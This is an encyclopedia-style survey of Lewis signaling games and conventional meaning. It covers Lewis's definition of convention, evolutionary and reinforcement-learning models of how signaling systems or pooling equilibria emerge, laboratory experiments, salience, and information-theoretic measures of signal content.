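# The Lewis signaling game and the emergence of conventional meaning

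## Lewis's game and what makes a signal conventional

A Lewis signaling game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and then chooses an act. Both earn the same reward if the act fits the state and nothing if it does not, whichever signal was sent. The signals mean nothing at the start, so the players can succeed reliably only if they come to match signals to states in the same way. The American philosopher David Lewis devised the game in the 1960s as part of a theory of social convention. Biologists, economists and linguists have since used games of this kind to study communication.

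Lewis was trying to defend a platitude that almost everyone accepts: words mean what they do by convention, and "big" could have meant small. But a convention sounds like an agreement, and people need words to agree on anything. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea in 1921 by picturing "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet to settle what to call a cow. W. V. Quine made the objection seriously, asking in his foreword to Lewis's book, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?"

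In *Convention* (1969), Lewis sets out the case against his own view that language is conventional. Nobody alive ever agreed to follow the rules of a language, and if some ancestors did, their descendants have forgotten it. The first agreement would also have needed a rudimentary language, whose own conventions must have come from somewhere else. As Lewis reports the view, Quine holds that people simply use language in regular ways, and that calling this "convention" adds nothing.

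Lewis conceded that no agreement took place, and set out to define convention so that it doesn't require one. He drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had studied games in which the players want to coordinate, and on David Hume, whose example of convention was two men in a boat who come to row in rhythm without promising each other anything.

### Coordination without agreement

In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes. Both speakers, A and B, wanted to be reconnected, but they failed if both called back at once or if both waited. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

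| | B calls back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A calls back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. It is strict if a player who changes alone always does worse. Both cells with 1s are strict equilibria. Lewis calls strict equilibria "proper". He counts a situation as a coordination problem only if the players' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two strict equilibria in which no player would be better off if he or any other single player had acted differently.

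Lewis requires at least two equilibria because players who understand their situation can often reason their way to a unique one. He proves this for finite two-player games with identical payoffs. If such a game has only one equilibrium, some option is never the best reply to anything, so the players can rule it out, then another, until one pair is left. The Oberlin callers cannot rule out any option this way, so reasoning alone does not settle which equilibrium to choose.

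A and B each need a belief about what the other will do. With these payoffs, A should ring back if A is more than half sure that B will wait. But B's choice depends on what B expects of A, so A may have to work out what B expects, and perhaps what B thinks A expects. Lewis doubts that people often get past the fourth level of this reasoning. Their matching expectations usually come from something outside the payoffs, such as an explicit agreement or salience, the property of standing out from the alternatives. Schelling asked people to name a time and place to meet a friend in New York without conferring, and most of them chose noon at Grand Central Station. A salient option could even be conspicuously bad, so long as everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it too.

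Precedent is a kind of salience, since what worked last time stands out, but a precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann rang Bob yesterday, the line dropped, and Ann called back. Today Bob rings Ann and the line drops again. Following precedent could mean that Ann calls back, or that the original caller, now Bob, does. Lewis relies on people tending to notice the same analogies, and on a run of precedents ruling out most of the rival ones. In Oberlin the residents settled on the original caller. Each success then gave people more reason to expect the same next time, and that expectation gave them a reason to conform.

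Critics consider salience the weakest part of Lewis's account. Margaret Gilbert objects that salience alone gives no reason to choose an option unless one can already assume that others will choose it, and Brian Skyrms has argued that evolution can produce signaling conventions without salience. Both objections concern how a convention starts and do not affect Lewis's definition of a convention.

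Lewis first gives a rough definition: everyone conforms to some regularity, everyone expects the others to, and everyone prefers to conform if they do, because general conformity is a strict equilibrium of a coordination problem. The fuller version comes later in the book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces it. It applies to a regularity in the way members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if the following hold every time the situation comes up, and if it is common knowledge in the population that they do:

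1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects the rest to follow it.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same order.
4. If all the others follow it, or all but one, everyone wants the last person to fall in line too.
5. Everyone would feel the same way about some rival regularity, one that nobody could follow together with the first.

Lewis then relaxes this to allow a few exceptions. The third and fourth clauses exclude equilibria that rest on conflict. His example is a party where the guests want to dress like the majority but would enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. Nobody regrets his own clothes, but many wish someone else had dressed differently, so their uniform dress is not a convention. The fifth clause introduces arbitrariness. In Oberlin, the rule could have been that the person who received the call rings back, or that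 the older of the two does. These alternatives need not be quite as good (the original caller is more likely to remember the number), only good enough that people would follow them if others did.

Common knowledge means, roughly, that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis's own notion is weaker. As Staudacher (2010) explains in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*, it requires a state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds. This state of affairs must also give everyone reason to believe the proposition in question, and reason to think that the others have reason to believe the state of affairs holds. Two drivers who pass each other, each on the right, meet this condition for the rule of the road. Staudacher points out that this involves no knowledge in the strict sense, since a reason to believe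 something can mislead. Lewis wanted the condition partly because of an odd case in which every driver keeps right only out of a false belief that all the others do so from blind habit. He thought such drivers had no real convention.

### The lanterns and the two-state game

Lewis's best-known example of signaling comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see whether the British troops are staying put, setting out by land, or setting out by sea. Paul Revere cannot see them, but he can warn the countryside. The sexton hangs no lantern in the belfry if they stay, one if they come by land, and two if they come by sea. Revere goes home if he sees none, warns of an attack by land if he sees one, and by sea if he sees two.

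Each man has a strategy, which in game theory means a full plan that covers every case he might meet, and the two plans work only if they match. Staudacher supposes that the sexton hangs no lantern if the troops are coming by sea, one if they are staying and two if they are coming by land, while Revere keeps to his old plan. The troops take to their boats, Revere sees a dark belfry and goes home, and nobody is warned. If Revere had changed his plan to match, the new code would have worked as well as the old one.

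Lewis observed that he had described the events "without mentioning the meaning of the signals", and that nothing important seemed to be missing. Anyone who follows the description can tell that two lanterns meant the sea. Lewis worked for years afterwards on what sort of meaning this is and how much of a language it could support. But the real Revere arranged the code in advance, in English, so the example does not itself break Russell's and Quine's regress. It shows only that a code already in use needs no agreement to sustain it.

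The smallest version of the game has two states, two signals and two acts. In Staudacher's example, one friend hears the weather forecast and shows the other a green or a red card, and the other takes a raincoat or sunglasses. The two friends developed this habit gradually. In the general version, the states are 1 and 2, the signals are *a* and *b*, and act 1 fits state 1 while act 2 fits state 2. The two states are equally likely. The sender chooses one of two signals in each state and so has four strategies. The receiver also has four. Each entry below is the average payoff, which is the same for both players.

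| Sender's strategy | *a* → act 1, *b* → act 2 | *a* → act 2, *b* → act 1 | always act 1 | always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **state 1 → *a*, state 2 → *b*** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **state 1 → *b*, state 2 → *a*** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **always *a*** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **always *b*** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two cells with a 1 are the signaling systems, in which every state has its own signal and every signal leads to the right act. The two cells with a 0 are perfect miscoordination, in which the sender's signals carry full information but the receiver always responds with the wrong act.

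The four cells in the bottom right-hand corner are also equilibria. In these pooling equilibria, the sender sends the same signal whatever the state, so the signals carry no information, and the receiver does the same thing whatever the signal. Both players would do better in a signaling system, but neither can get there alone. If only the sender begins to report the state, or only the receiver begins to respond to the signal, the payoff is still 1/2. The other eight cells worth 1/2 are not equilibria. In each of them only one player uses the signals, and the other can raise the payoff to 1 by switching to the matching strategy.

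The two kinds of equilibrium differ in strictness. In the top left-hand cell, if either the sender or the receiver alone changes strategy, the payoff falls from 1 to 0 or 1/2. In any pooling equilibrium, every other entry in its row and column is also 1/2, so a player who deviates alone loses nothing and has no incentive to switch back. Pooling therefore fails Lewis's definition, because neither player has a reason to care whether the other keeps to it.

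Lewis hardly had to deal with pooling because, as Staudacher explains, he confined his analysis to what he called admissible strategies, in which the sender never uses the same signal for two states and the receiver never responds to two signals with the same act. This leaves only the top left-hand quarter of the table, which has the same form as the problem of two people who want to meet and must choose between two places. But the restriction assumes that both players already use the signals to tell states apart, which a theory of how signaling begins would have to explain.

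The table also makes precise the claim that meaning is arbitrary. Swapping the names of the two signals throughout turns the first sender strategy into the second, the first receiver strategy into the second, and so one signaling system into the other. Every payoff stays the same, because payoffs depend only on which act follows which state. So nothing in the rules of the game favors *a* over *b* as the signal for state 1. If the players end up with one system, the explanation has to come from outside the rules, from their history or from what they find salient.

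The same holds for larger games. With *n* states, *n* signals and *n* acts, a signaling system gives each state its own signal, which determines the receiver's best plan. There are *n* choices of signal for the first state, *n* − 1 for the second and so on, which makes *n*! systems. The sexton and Revere had six to choose from, out of 729 possible pairs of plans (27 for each man). A game with ten states has 3,628,800 signaling systems.

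### Hard cases for the definition

In 1975 the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe as a matter of religion that no other language is possible. Their words are surely still conventional, but they don't meet Lewis's definition, which requires common knowledge that a workable rival exists. Burge still required a rival, but he didn't require anyone to know about it. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a practice is arbitrary if it arose by historical accident and its members could, with similar effort, have learned an incompatible practice that did the same job. Arbitrariness then belongs to the "logic of the situation". The signaling game supports Burge, because the symmetry between the two signaling systems is a fact about the payoffs and holds whether or not either player has ever thought of the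 other system.

Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked the common-knowledge condition as a whole. Staudacher gives a simple argument that it is too strong. If a single speaker of Welsh is unsure whether all the others meet the conditions, then not everyone knows that everyone knows, and by the definition Welsh is not a convention. The argument needs some adjustment for Lewis's weaker notion of common knowledge, but it is hard to believe that any state of affairs gives every member of a large population the required reasons.

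Lewis replied that people need not actually go through the reasoning. It is enough that their beliefs and desires would justify what they do, and that they would correct a habit that began to work against them. Nor do they need a general theory of their own convention, so long as they have the right expectations in each case as it arises. According to Lewis, a child who conforms for no reason is not yet a party to the convention, and he accepts that the child's command of the language is therefore incomplete. In 1975 he went further and allowed merely potential knowledge to count. These replies accommodate ordinary speakers who don't reflect on their language, but they help much less with Burge's believers, who reject the idea that another language is possible.

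Staudacher would drop the common knowledge condition, which seems right, at least for signaling. A player who deviates alone from a signaling system does worse, regardless of what the players know about each other's knowledge. Without the condition, Lewis's drivers count as having a convention despite their false beliefs, but this is a minor drawback.

A different challenge concerns the fifth clause, which a regularity either meets or fails. Lewis says that if even two languages are humanly possible, a population uses one of them by convention. By this standard, a code that would emerge in ninety-nine populations out of a hundred is still conventional, because another was possible. Cailin O'Connor proposed in 2021 that arbitrariness comes in degrees, and offered an information-theoretic measure of it based on how likely each outcome was to emerge. Entropy, the standard measure of this kind,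 illustrates the idea. Two equally likely codes have an entropy of one bit, while a ninety-nine to one split has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. O'Connor concludes that "almost everything is at least a little conventional" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Lewis did allow for degrees of convention, but his measure tracks how nearly a population satisfies the clauses, for instance how many people conform. It does not measure how evenly matched the alternatives were, so O'Connor's point stands. The *n*! systems are equally arbitrary only when the signals differ in nothing but their names. The six lantern codes, for example, are interchangeable in theory, but in a real belfry a dark window takes no effort, and a sexton would naturally keep it for the nights when nothing happens.

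*Convention for One*, a short 2026 paper, denies that a convention needs at least two people, which everyone so far has taken for granted. In its main example, Kate has to take a pill during the night or early in the morning, but each time she wakes she cannot remember whether she has taken it. She starts tipping the bottle over once she has taken the pill, though she could just as well have used the reverse code. *Convention for One* treats this as the two-state game. The states are "taken" and "not taken", the signals are an overturned and an upright bottle, the sender is the earlier Kate, and the receiver is the later one.

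Andrei Marmor argued in 1996 that a person cannot have a convention with herself, because coordination problems arise from ignorance of what others do and nobody is ignorant of her own past acts. But Kate is plainly ignorant of hers. Lewis came close to the idea of such a convention in 1975, when he remarked that one might think of a convention among "different time-slices of the same man", though he seems not to have meant it literally. His own theory gives him little ground for rejecting the idea, since he called the rhythm of two rowers a convention even though it holds between only two people for a few minutes.

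The paper's other examples are less convincing. One is a man who learned to program in Python and stays with it because switching would take effort. On this account, he is following a convention with his future self, but by that standard most habits and skills would be conventions. *Convention for One* accepts that some of its cases are borderline, and that it has no decisive answer to someone who insists that conventions are social by definition. Kate's bottle is much harder to dismiss. When she sees it upright, she knows she still has a pill to take, but only because of how she has used the bottle before.

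## Signaling systems or pooling: what evolution and learning reach

Lewis let his players choose only among strategies that already tell the states apart, and he relied on salience and precedent to lead them to one signaling system. Brian Skyrms wanted to do without that restriction and without salience and precedent. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), he replaced Lewis's reasoners with populations whose members follow a fixed strategy and leave more offspring the more successful their strategy is. He concluded that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty". Jacob Bernoulli had called a thing morally certain if its probability falls short of certainty by too little to notice. Skyrms later tested the claim on harder versions of the game in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of his 2010 book *Signals*.

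### The easy case

Skyrms's model of evolution is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If p(A) is the share of the population that follows strategy A, U(A) is the average payoff to A, and U is the average payoff in the whole population, then

dp(A)/dt = p(A)[U(A) − U]

A strategy that nobody follows stays at zero, however good it would be, because nobody passes it on. Huttegger (2007) points out in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that the equation, which comes from biology, also fits people who imitate whoever is doing well.

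Take a population of senders and a separate population of receivers, with two equally likely states. To begin with, everyone follows one of the two signaling systems. Let p be the share of senders who follow the first system and q the share of receivers who do. A sender who follows the first system succeeds only with the receivers who follow it too, and so earns q on average, while a sender who follows the second earns 1 − q. The average over all senders is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Putting these into the replicator equation, and doing the same for the receivers, gives

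dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

So the first system gains among senders whenever more than half of the receivers follow it, and among receivers whenever more than half of the senders do. Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.55. Then dp/dt is 0.024 and dq/dt is about 0.05. q grows faster because the majority among senders is larger. By the time p reaches 0.8, q has nearly caught up at 0.79, and p is growing about four times as fast as it did at the start. Growth then slows as fewer followers of the second system remain, and both shares approach 1.

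If q starts at 0.3 instead, the two populations at first move in opposite directions, but they end up with the second system. The outcome depends on whether p + q starts above or below 1. Populations that start exactly on the line p + q = 1 never reach either system, but any disturbance pushes them off it. Which convention the populations reach therefore depends on where they start, and their members don't have to reason about anything.

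This version is still too easy because it keeps Lewis's restriction. Skyrms lifted it and allowed all four strategies on each side. The pooling equilibria come back, but they don't last. Everyone in a pooling population earns 1/2. A few mutants who follow a signaling system can earn the same against the natives and 1 against each other, so they spread. Huttegger proved that the starting points from which the population fails to reach a signaling system have measure zero, so a random starting point has probability zero of being one of them. The results so far support Skyrms's claim of moral certainty.

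### Where evolution gets stuck

When state 1 occurs 90 percent of the time, receivers who ignore the signals and always do act 1 earn 0.9. Suppose half of the senders always send *a* and the other half always send *b*. A mutant receiver who follows the signals does act 1 half the time and act 2 half the time, regardless of the state, and earns only 0.5. Mutant senders who report the state earn the same as other senders, because the receivers ignore the signals.

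Pooling is hard to escape when one state is much more likely than the other. If a share *s* of the senders follow a signaling system and the rest are split as before, a receiver who acts on the signals earns 0.5 + 0.5*s*. This beats the 0.9 earned by ignoring them only if *s* is above 0.8. When the states are equally likely, ignoring the signals earns 0.5, so even a few informative senders make it worthwhile to listen.

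Pooling becomes more likely as the probabilities of the states become more unequal. Huttegger's simulations suggest that when one state is almost certain, nearly as many starting points lead to pooling as to signaling. But pooling also loses less of the possible payoff as one state becomes more likely, and only a tenth when that state has a probability of 90 percent. Unequal probabilities are also less of a problem for the signals that biologists care most about, since a rare state can matter a great deal. If the 10 percent state is a predator, and the right response to it is worth nine times as much as the right response to the common state, pooling is no more likely than if the states were equally probable and equally important.

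The other failure needs no inequality at all. With three equally likely states, a population can settle on a code like this one:

| State | Signal sent | Act that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | act 1 or act 2 |
| 2 | *a* | act 1 or act 2 |
| 3 | *b* or *c* | act 3 |

This is a partial pooling equilibrium, in which signals separate some states but not others. The receiver always chooses the right act in state 3. States 1 and 2 share a signal, so the receiver has to guess between them and is right half the time on average. The overall success rate is 2/3, compared with 1/3 under total pooling.

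The code wastes a signal, since *b* and *c* both indicate state 3, but a mutant can't profitably use *c* for state 2 as long as some senders use it for state 3. Receivers answer *c* with act 3, so a sender who tries it in state 2 always fails, whereas *a* would have worked some of the time. A receiver who answers *c* with act 2 fails whenever the natives use it for state 3. Mutants can invade only at the extremes, such as when all senders use *b* for state 3 and all receivers answer *a* with act 1. Then *c* is unused and state 2 always fails, so mutants who use *c* for state 2 lose nothing against the natives and gain from each other.

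Skyrms reports simulations by Kevin Zollman in which 4.7 percent of trials ended in partial pooling and the rest in a signaling system. Huttegger proved that with three or more states, whatever their probabilities, a positive share of starting points never leads to a signaling system. According to Huttegger, Christina Pawlowitsch showed that the stable outcomes that fall short of a signaling system still involve partial communication.

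### Mutation and assortment

A population can drift out of these traps. Once receivers ignore the signals, selection no longer acts on the senders, and their mix of habits can drift until it reaches an extreme where signalers can invade. Huttegger concluded that only signaling systems are robust to both selection and drift. This is a reason for optimism, but it leaves open how long a population takes to reach a signaling system.

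Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, added mutation to the two-state game, so that a small fraction of each generation takes up a strategy at random. Mutation evens out the numbers of senders who always send *a* and those who always send *b*, which reduces the range of pooling equilibria to a single point. If senders and receivers mutate at the same low rate, the stability of that point depends on the probability of the likelier state. Below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79, the point is unstable and almost every population comes to signal. Above the threshold, it attracts nearby populations, and some stay there. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable at any probability, presumably because mutant receivers who respond to signals give senders a reason to send informative ones, but receivers won't necessarily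 mutate more often than senders.

Mutation is more effective against partial pooling. In *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015), Hofbauer and Huttegger proved that, with three equally likely states, the only stable outcomes lie close to signaling systems. These outcomes are not exact signaling systems because mutation keeps introducing a few individuals with other strategies.

Skyrms's other remedy is assortment, the tendency of like to meet like, which biologists use to explain altruism. In his model, a strategy with population share p meets its own kind with probability p + e(1 − p), where e runs from 0 for random meetings to 1 for perfect sorting. Suppose the likelier state has probability 0.8 and each individual is sender half the time and receiver half the time. In the pooling population that best resists invasion, the natives earn 0.8. A rare signaler who meets a native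 earns 0.8 as a sender and 0.5 as a receiver, an average of 0.65, but earns 1 with another signaler. Signaling can invade once e + 0.65(1 − e) exceeds 0.8, which requires an e above about 0.43. Skyrms puts this threshold at about 0.45. Some degree of assortment always works unless one state is certain, but the amount required rises quickly as the likelier state becomes more probable. At a probability of 0.9, e must exceed two-thirds.

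In 2010, Skyrms wrote "I was wrong" about his earlier claim and concluded that signaling can often emerge spontaneously but isn't always a moral certainty.

### Learning with urns

Evolution needs a population, but two individuals can also develop a code by trial and error. The standard model is Roth–Erev learning, in which the chance of a choice is proportional to the total reward it has earned so far. If we picture the choices as draws from urns, the sender has an urn for each state, and in the two-state game each urn starts with one *a* ball and one *b* ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act.

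Suppose state 1 comes up. The sender draws a *b* ball from the state 1 urn and sends *b*. The receiver draws an act 1 ball from the *b* urn, and they succeed. Each returns the ball drawn and adds another of the same kind. If the receiver had drawn act 2, both players would have returned their balls and added nothing.

After one lucky draw, the state 1 urn holds one *a* and two *b*'s, and the receiver's *b* urn favors act 1 by two to one. The probability of success has risen from 0.5 to about 0.61 in state 1 and fallen to about 0.42 in state 2. But in state 2, *a* now works half the time and *b* only a third of the time, so the signals have begun to separate, and future rewards will tend to pull the sender toward *a* in that state.

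Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that with two equally likely states this process ends in a signaling system with probability 1. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018) extended the analysis to any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, and they worked out which codes can finally emerge. In these codes, a state with several signals (synonyms) never shares any of them with another state (which would make the shared signal a bottleneck). Suppose the sender uses *a* only in state 1 but uses *b* in both state 1 and state 2. In state 1, *a* always earns a reward and *b* only sometimes does, so the sender gradually stops using *b* there.

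The theorem also shows that every code that obeys this rule and leaves out no state or signal has a positive probability of being the final one. With three states and three signals, the final code can therefore be a signaling system or the partial pooling code in the table above. With more states, it can be worse. In a five-state game, the sender could use four of the signals for one state and the fifth for the other four states, for a success rate of 2/5.

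Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, simulated urn learners for a million plays per run and reported failure rates of 9.6 percent with three states, 21.9 percent with four and 59.4 percent with eight. He counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 0.8, although the eight-state figure matches the share of runs that ended below 0.875. Running the simulations longer doesn't seem to help much. In the four-state game, 19 of 100 runs were still failing after a hundred million plays.

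Unequal state probabilities also make learners less likely to reach a signaling system. With three equally likely states, 92 of 100 runs reached one. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, only 12 did, and with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, none did. Even so, Barrett never saw learners succeed less than half the time when they had as many signals as states, and he conjectured that they never would. Given the theorem of Hu and colleagues, the five-state code above shows that the conjecture is false, but such codes must be very rare, since none of Barrett's thousand eight-state runs ended with a success rate below one half.

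Small changes to the learning rule make a large difference. When Barrett had the four-state learners remove a ball after each failure as well as add one after each success, the share of successful runs rose from 78 to 99 percent. Removing two balls lowered it to 76 percent, and in the eight-state game removing even one severely hurt learning. Randomly disturbing the learners' memories worked in every run if the disturbance was large enough. So did a more elaborate rule with parameters fitted to human behavior, at least with three states. Adding a spare signal cut three-state failures from 12 to 1.5 percent, though it introduced some redundancy.

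Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), attributes pooling to how the urns are set up. A sender who draws only from the urn for state 2 cannot take into account that signal *a* is already used for state 1. Shearer instead gives the sender an urn for each signal, filled with balls for states. The sender draws from the urns in a fixed order and uses the first signal whose ball matches the state. The receiver goes through the acts in the same way. Once the *a* urn is full of state 1 balls, it almost never yields a ball for state 2, so a sender in state 2 almost always moves on to a later signal.

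Shearer concludes that this rule always leads to a signaling system, for any number of states and any probabilities. The printed proof assumes that the process settles down and shows that it must then settle on a signaling system. It gives the full argument for two states but omits the longer general version. Simulations are consistent with the result. With five states of very unequal probability, 99.1 percent of 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9 percent after ten million plays. The model departs slightly from Lewis's game because a sender who draws no matching ball stays silent, and a receiver may likewise do nothing. But the rule is no more demanding to follow than the ordinary urn rule, so simple learning does not inevitably lead to partial pooling.

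### People in the laboratory

Ten million plays is far more practice than any person gets. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues gave people 60 rounds. They ran 20 sessions, each with six students as senders and six as receivers, and paired them at random in every round. The states were symbols such as @ and !, and the signals were other symbols with no obvious order or connection to them. The computer also shuffled the symbols' positions on the screen. After each round, subjects saw only their own pair's state, signal and act. They received a fee for showing up, plus four dollars for a success and one for a failure in each of two rounds that the computer picked at random.

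The subjects knew the rules and the payoffs. The experimenters withheld only the probabilities of the states, so that receivers could not decide in advance to bet on the common one. In the two-state game, however, they warned subjects that the symbols might not be equally likely. They avoided mentioning communication and called the players "role 1" and "role 2" participants, but they described the sender's choice as a "signal".

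Bruner and colleagues tested four predictions from the theory.

The first was that two equally likely states would lead to a signaling system. This held in all four runs, and by round 30 most subjects were following a signaling system. But few groups were perfect. One sender kept sending the same signal in both states while every receiver was following the system.

The second prediction was that groups would end up either signaling or pooling when the states were not equally likely. When the likelier state had a probability of 0.7, seven of eight groups learned to signal or nearly did, and the other pooled. At 0.9, four of eight groups failed to signal. Only one of those four pooled cleanly, though two came close. In the fourth, receivers relied on signals that carried little information and would have done better to ignore them, so the group was not at an equilibrium. Bruner and colleagues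 count the prediction as supported, which seems generous for the 0.9 runs.

The third prediction was that a stronger bias would mean more pooling. Failures did rise with the stronger bias, from one run in eight to four in eight, but if the five failures had fallen at random among the 16 runs, a split at least this lopsided would have come up about one time in seven. Senders in the 0.9 runs met the rare state only about six times, so some groups may have run out of time.

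The fourth prediction was that with three equally likely states, groups would usually reach a signaling system and sometimes partial pooling. Three of ten runs reached a signaling system, and none reached partial pooling. The other seven had not settled after 60 rounds, although every group did better in its last ten rounds than in its first ten. The theory's most interesting prediction therefore remains untested, because we can't tell where groups that were still learning would have stopped.

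Bruner and colleagues also simulated groups of 12 urn learners, which needed an average of 6,789 rounds to reach a 95 percent success rate with two equally likely states, and 43,993 rounds with three. The students were obviously learning in a more sophisticated way than the urn learners. They already used language, knew the structure of the game and had heard the word "signal", so the experiment is good evidence that people can build a code without agreeing on one, but much weaker evidence about creatures that have never had a language.

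### Chance or salience

Different groups in the experiment attached different signals to the same states, as one would expect if chance picked the code. Skyrms holds that it does. He wrote in 1996 that in an evolutionary theory salience "is no longer required", because random variation will eventually tip a population toward one convention and selection will then establish it. Huttegger agrees, and adds that explanations that appeal to salience may assume what they are meant to explain. For example, Lewis had suggested warning others of quicksand by leaving a scarecrow in it up to the chest, but a passerby would understand the warning only if they already saw the scarecrow as standing for a person.

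The economist Robert Sugden disagrees in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, although he had published a similar theory of how conventions start a decade before Skyrms. His objection concerns how learners get from an accident to a habit. Suppose that Oberlin has no convention about dropped calls, and that for a month, by chance, original callers ring back more often than not. This can grow into a convention only if people notice the pattern and expect it to continue. But chance produces countless patterns. In another month, original callers might mostly have rung back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays and waited on other days. That regularity would be just as real, but hardly anyone would notice it, and it would probably disappear before it took hold. Sugden therefore argues that a convention starts when an accident fits a pattern that people are already disposed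 to notice, and that they must be disposed to notice the same patterns.

The objection applies to how the models are built, though not directly to a population under the replicator dynamics, which doesn't notice or expect anything. An urn learner has one urn for each state and one for each signal, but none for other features, such as the day of the week. The modeler has already decided which features the learner can respond to, and Sugden is right that chance did not make that choice. Skyrms is right that, once the features are fixed, chance is enough to choose among the *n*! signaling systems, since they are all alike.

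Later modelers have tried to explain part of that list. VanDrunen and Herrmann, in *Naturalizing Natural Salience*, describe a game in which the receiver has an additional urn that determines whether it pays attention to the sender's behavior or to something else. Receivers can learn to watch the sender while the two are still working out the code, although the modeler still supplies the options. Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui (2012), in *Salience as an emergent property*, have people choose actions that resemble those that worked in similar problems before, and find that this favors conventions based on the similarities people perceive most reliably. Salience can therefore be a product of learning as well as a condition for it. In some of VanDrunen and Herrmann's models, however, salience makes it harder for a code to develop, because when signals already have a natural association with a state,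 the players can earn rewards without passing on much information.

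## What a signal means: information, content and structure

In a signaling system, every signal goes with one state and one act, so there are two ways to read it. Two lanterns in the belfry could mean that the British are coming by sea, or that Revere should warn of an attack by sea. Lewis allowed both readings. Franke's *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* explains that a signal's indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender uses it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers.

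### Reports and instructions

Lewis distinguished reports from instructions by asking who has to deliberate. A signal is an instruction if the sender works out what to do and the receiver does it, and a report if the sender passes on what he sees and the receiver decides what to do. The lanterns are neither by this test, since both men had settled their plans beforehand.

Huttegger built the test into a game in which each player also chooses whether to deliberate. If a monkey sees a predator about to strike, the others have no time to think, so the caller must choose their response for them. If the predator is still some way off, the caller can report it and let the others pick a sturdy tree. The players succeed only if the right player deliberates in each state, so a successful code has an instruction for the first state and a report for the second.

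Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes two objections to this model. Franke pointed out that linguists don't identify imperatives by finding out who deliberated. Zollman argued that a report should fully identify the state but not the act, and an instruction the act but not the state, whereas Huttegger's signals identify both. In Zollman's own game, a sender has to get two receivers to do different things. The sender can give both the same report of the state and let each work out his own part, or give each a separate instruction. Either way, the code contains only reports or only instructions.

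Chen wanted a code with both statements and commands, in which part of each signal marks which kind it is, as grammar does in "The door is closed" and "Close the door". In his game, the sender sees two features of the state and sends a two-part signal. The receiver gets the signal and sees a third feature. The first feature determines whether the third one matters. In the codes that interest Chen, the first part of the signal tracks the first feature and the second part tracks the second. The receiver uses the first part to decide whether to act on the second part directly or combine it with the third feature.

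When simulated urn learners reach an optimal code, it is such a code about a third of the time. This is the rate expected by chance, since 8 of the 24 optimal codes are of this kind. Simple learning can therefore produce a marker for instructions, but nothing in the game favors codes that have one.

### Measuring information

Lewis also argued that signalers who follow a convention meet Paul Grice's definition of meaning something. Grice required a speaker to intend an effect on the audience, and to intend it to come about through the audience's recognizing that intention. This is no help with bacteria or neurons, which have no intentions. Skyrms therefore started from the probabilities alone. A signal carries information about a state if the state is more or less likely given the signal than it was before. The quantity of information in signal *m* is

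I(m) = Σ p(s|m) log₂[p(s|m)/p(s)]

where the sum runs over all states *s*. Its informational content is the list of the separate terms log₂[p(s|m)/p(s)], one for each state. A positive term means that the signal raises the probability of that state, and a negative one means that the signal lowers it. If the signal rules a state out, the term is minus infinity, though it adds nothing to the quantity because p(s|m) is zero.

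These values are for three equally likely states under the partial pooling code from the previous section, in which the sender uses *a* for both state 1 and state 2.

| Signal | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Quantity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* in a signaling system** | 1.585 | −∞ | −∞ | 1.585 |
| ***a* in partial pooling** | 0.585 | 0.585 | −∞ | 0.585 |
| ***b* or *c* in partial pooling** | −∞ | −∞ | 1.585 | 1.585 |
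| **any signal in total pooling** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the probability of state 1 rises from 1/3 to 1, and log₂ 3 is 1.585. In the second, the probabilities of two states rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and log₂ 1.5 is 0.585. The partial pooling code uses *a* two-thirds of the time, so it carries 0.918 bits per signal on average. When the states are not equally likely, the signal for a rarer state carries more information. If a predator is present 10 percent of the time, a perfectly reliable alarm carries 3.32 bits and an equally reliable all-clear carries 0.15.

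The measure also applies to players who are still learning. The urn learners of the previous section began with signals that carried no information. After their first success, signal *b* carried about 0.015 bits about the state. In the two-state game, this eventually grows to one bit.

Signals also carry information about acts, measured in the same way. In perfect miscoordination, each signal in the two-state game carries a full bit about the state and a full bit about the act, yet every act is wrong and both players get a payoff of zero. Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, concluded that successful communication requires not only information but also a receiver who acts as he would if he knew the state directly. This condition is sensible, but it depends on the payoffs, which the information measure leaves out.

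### Signals that cannot be false

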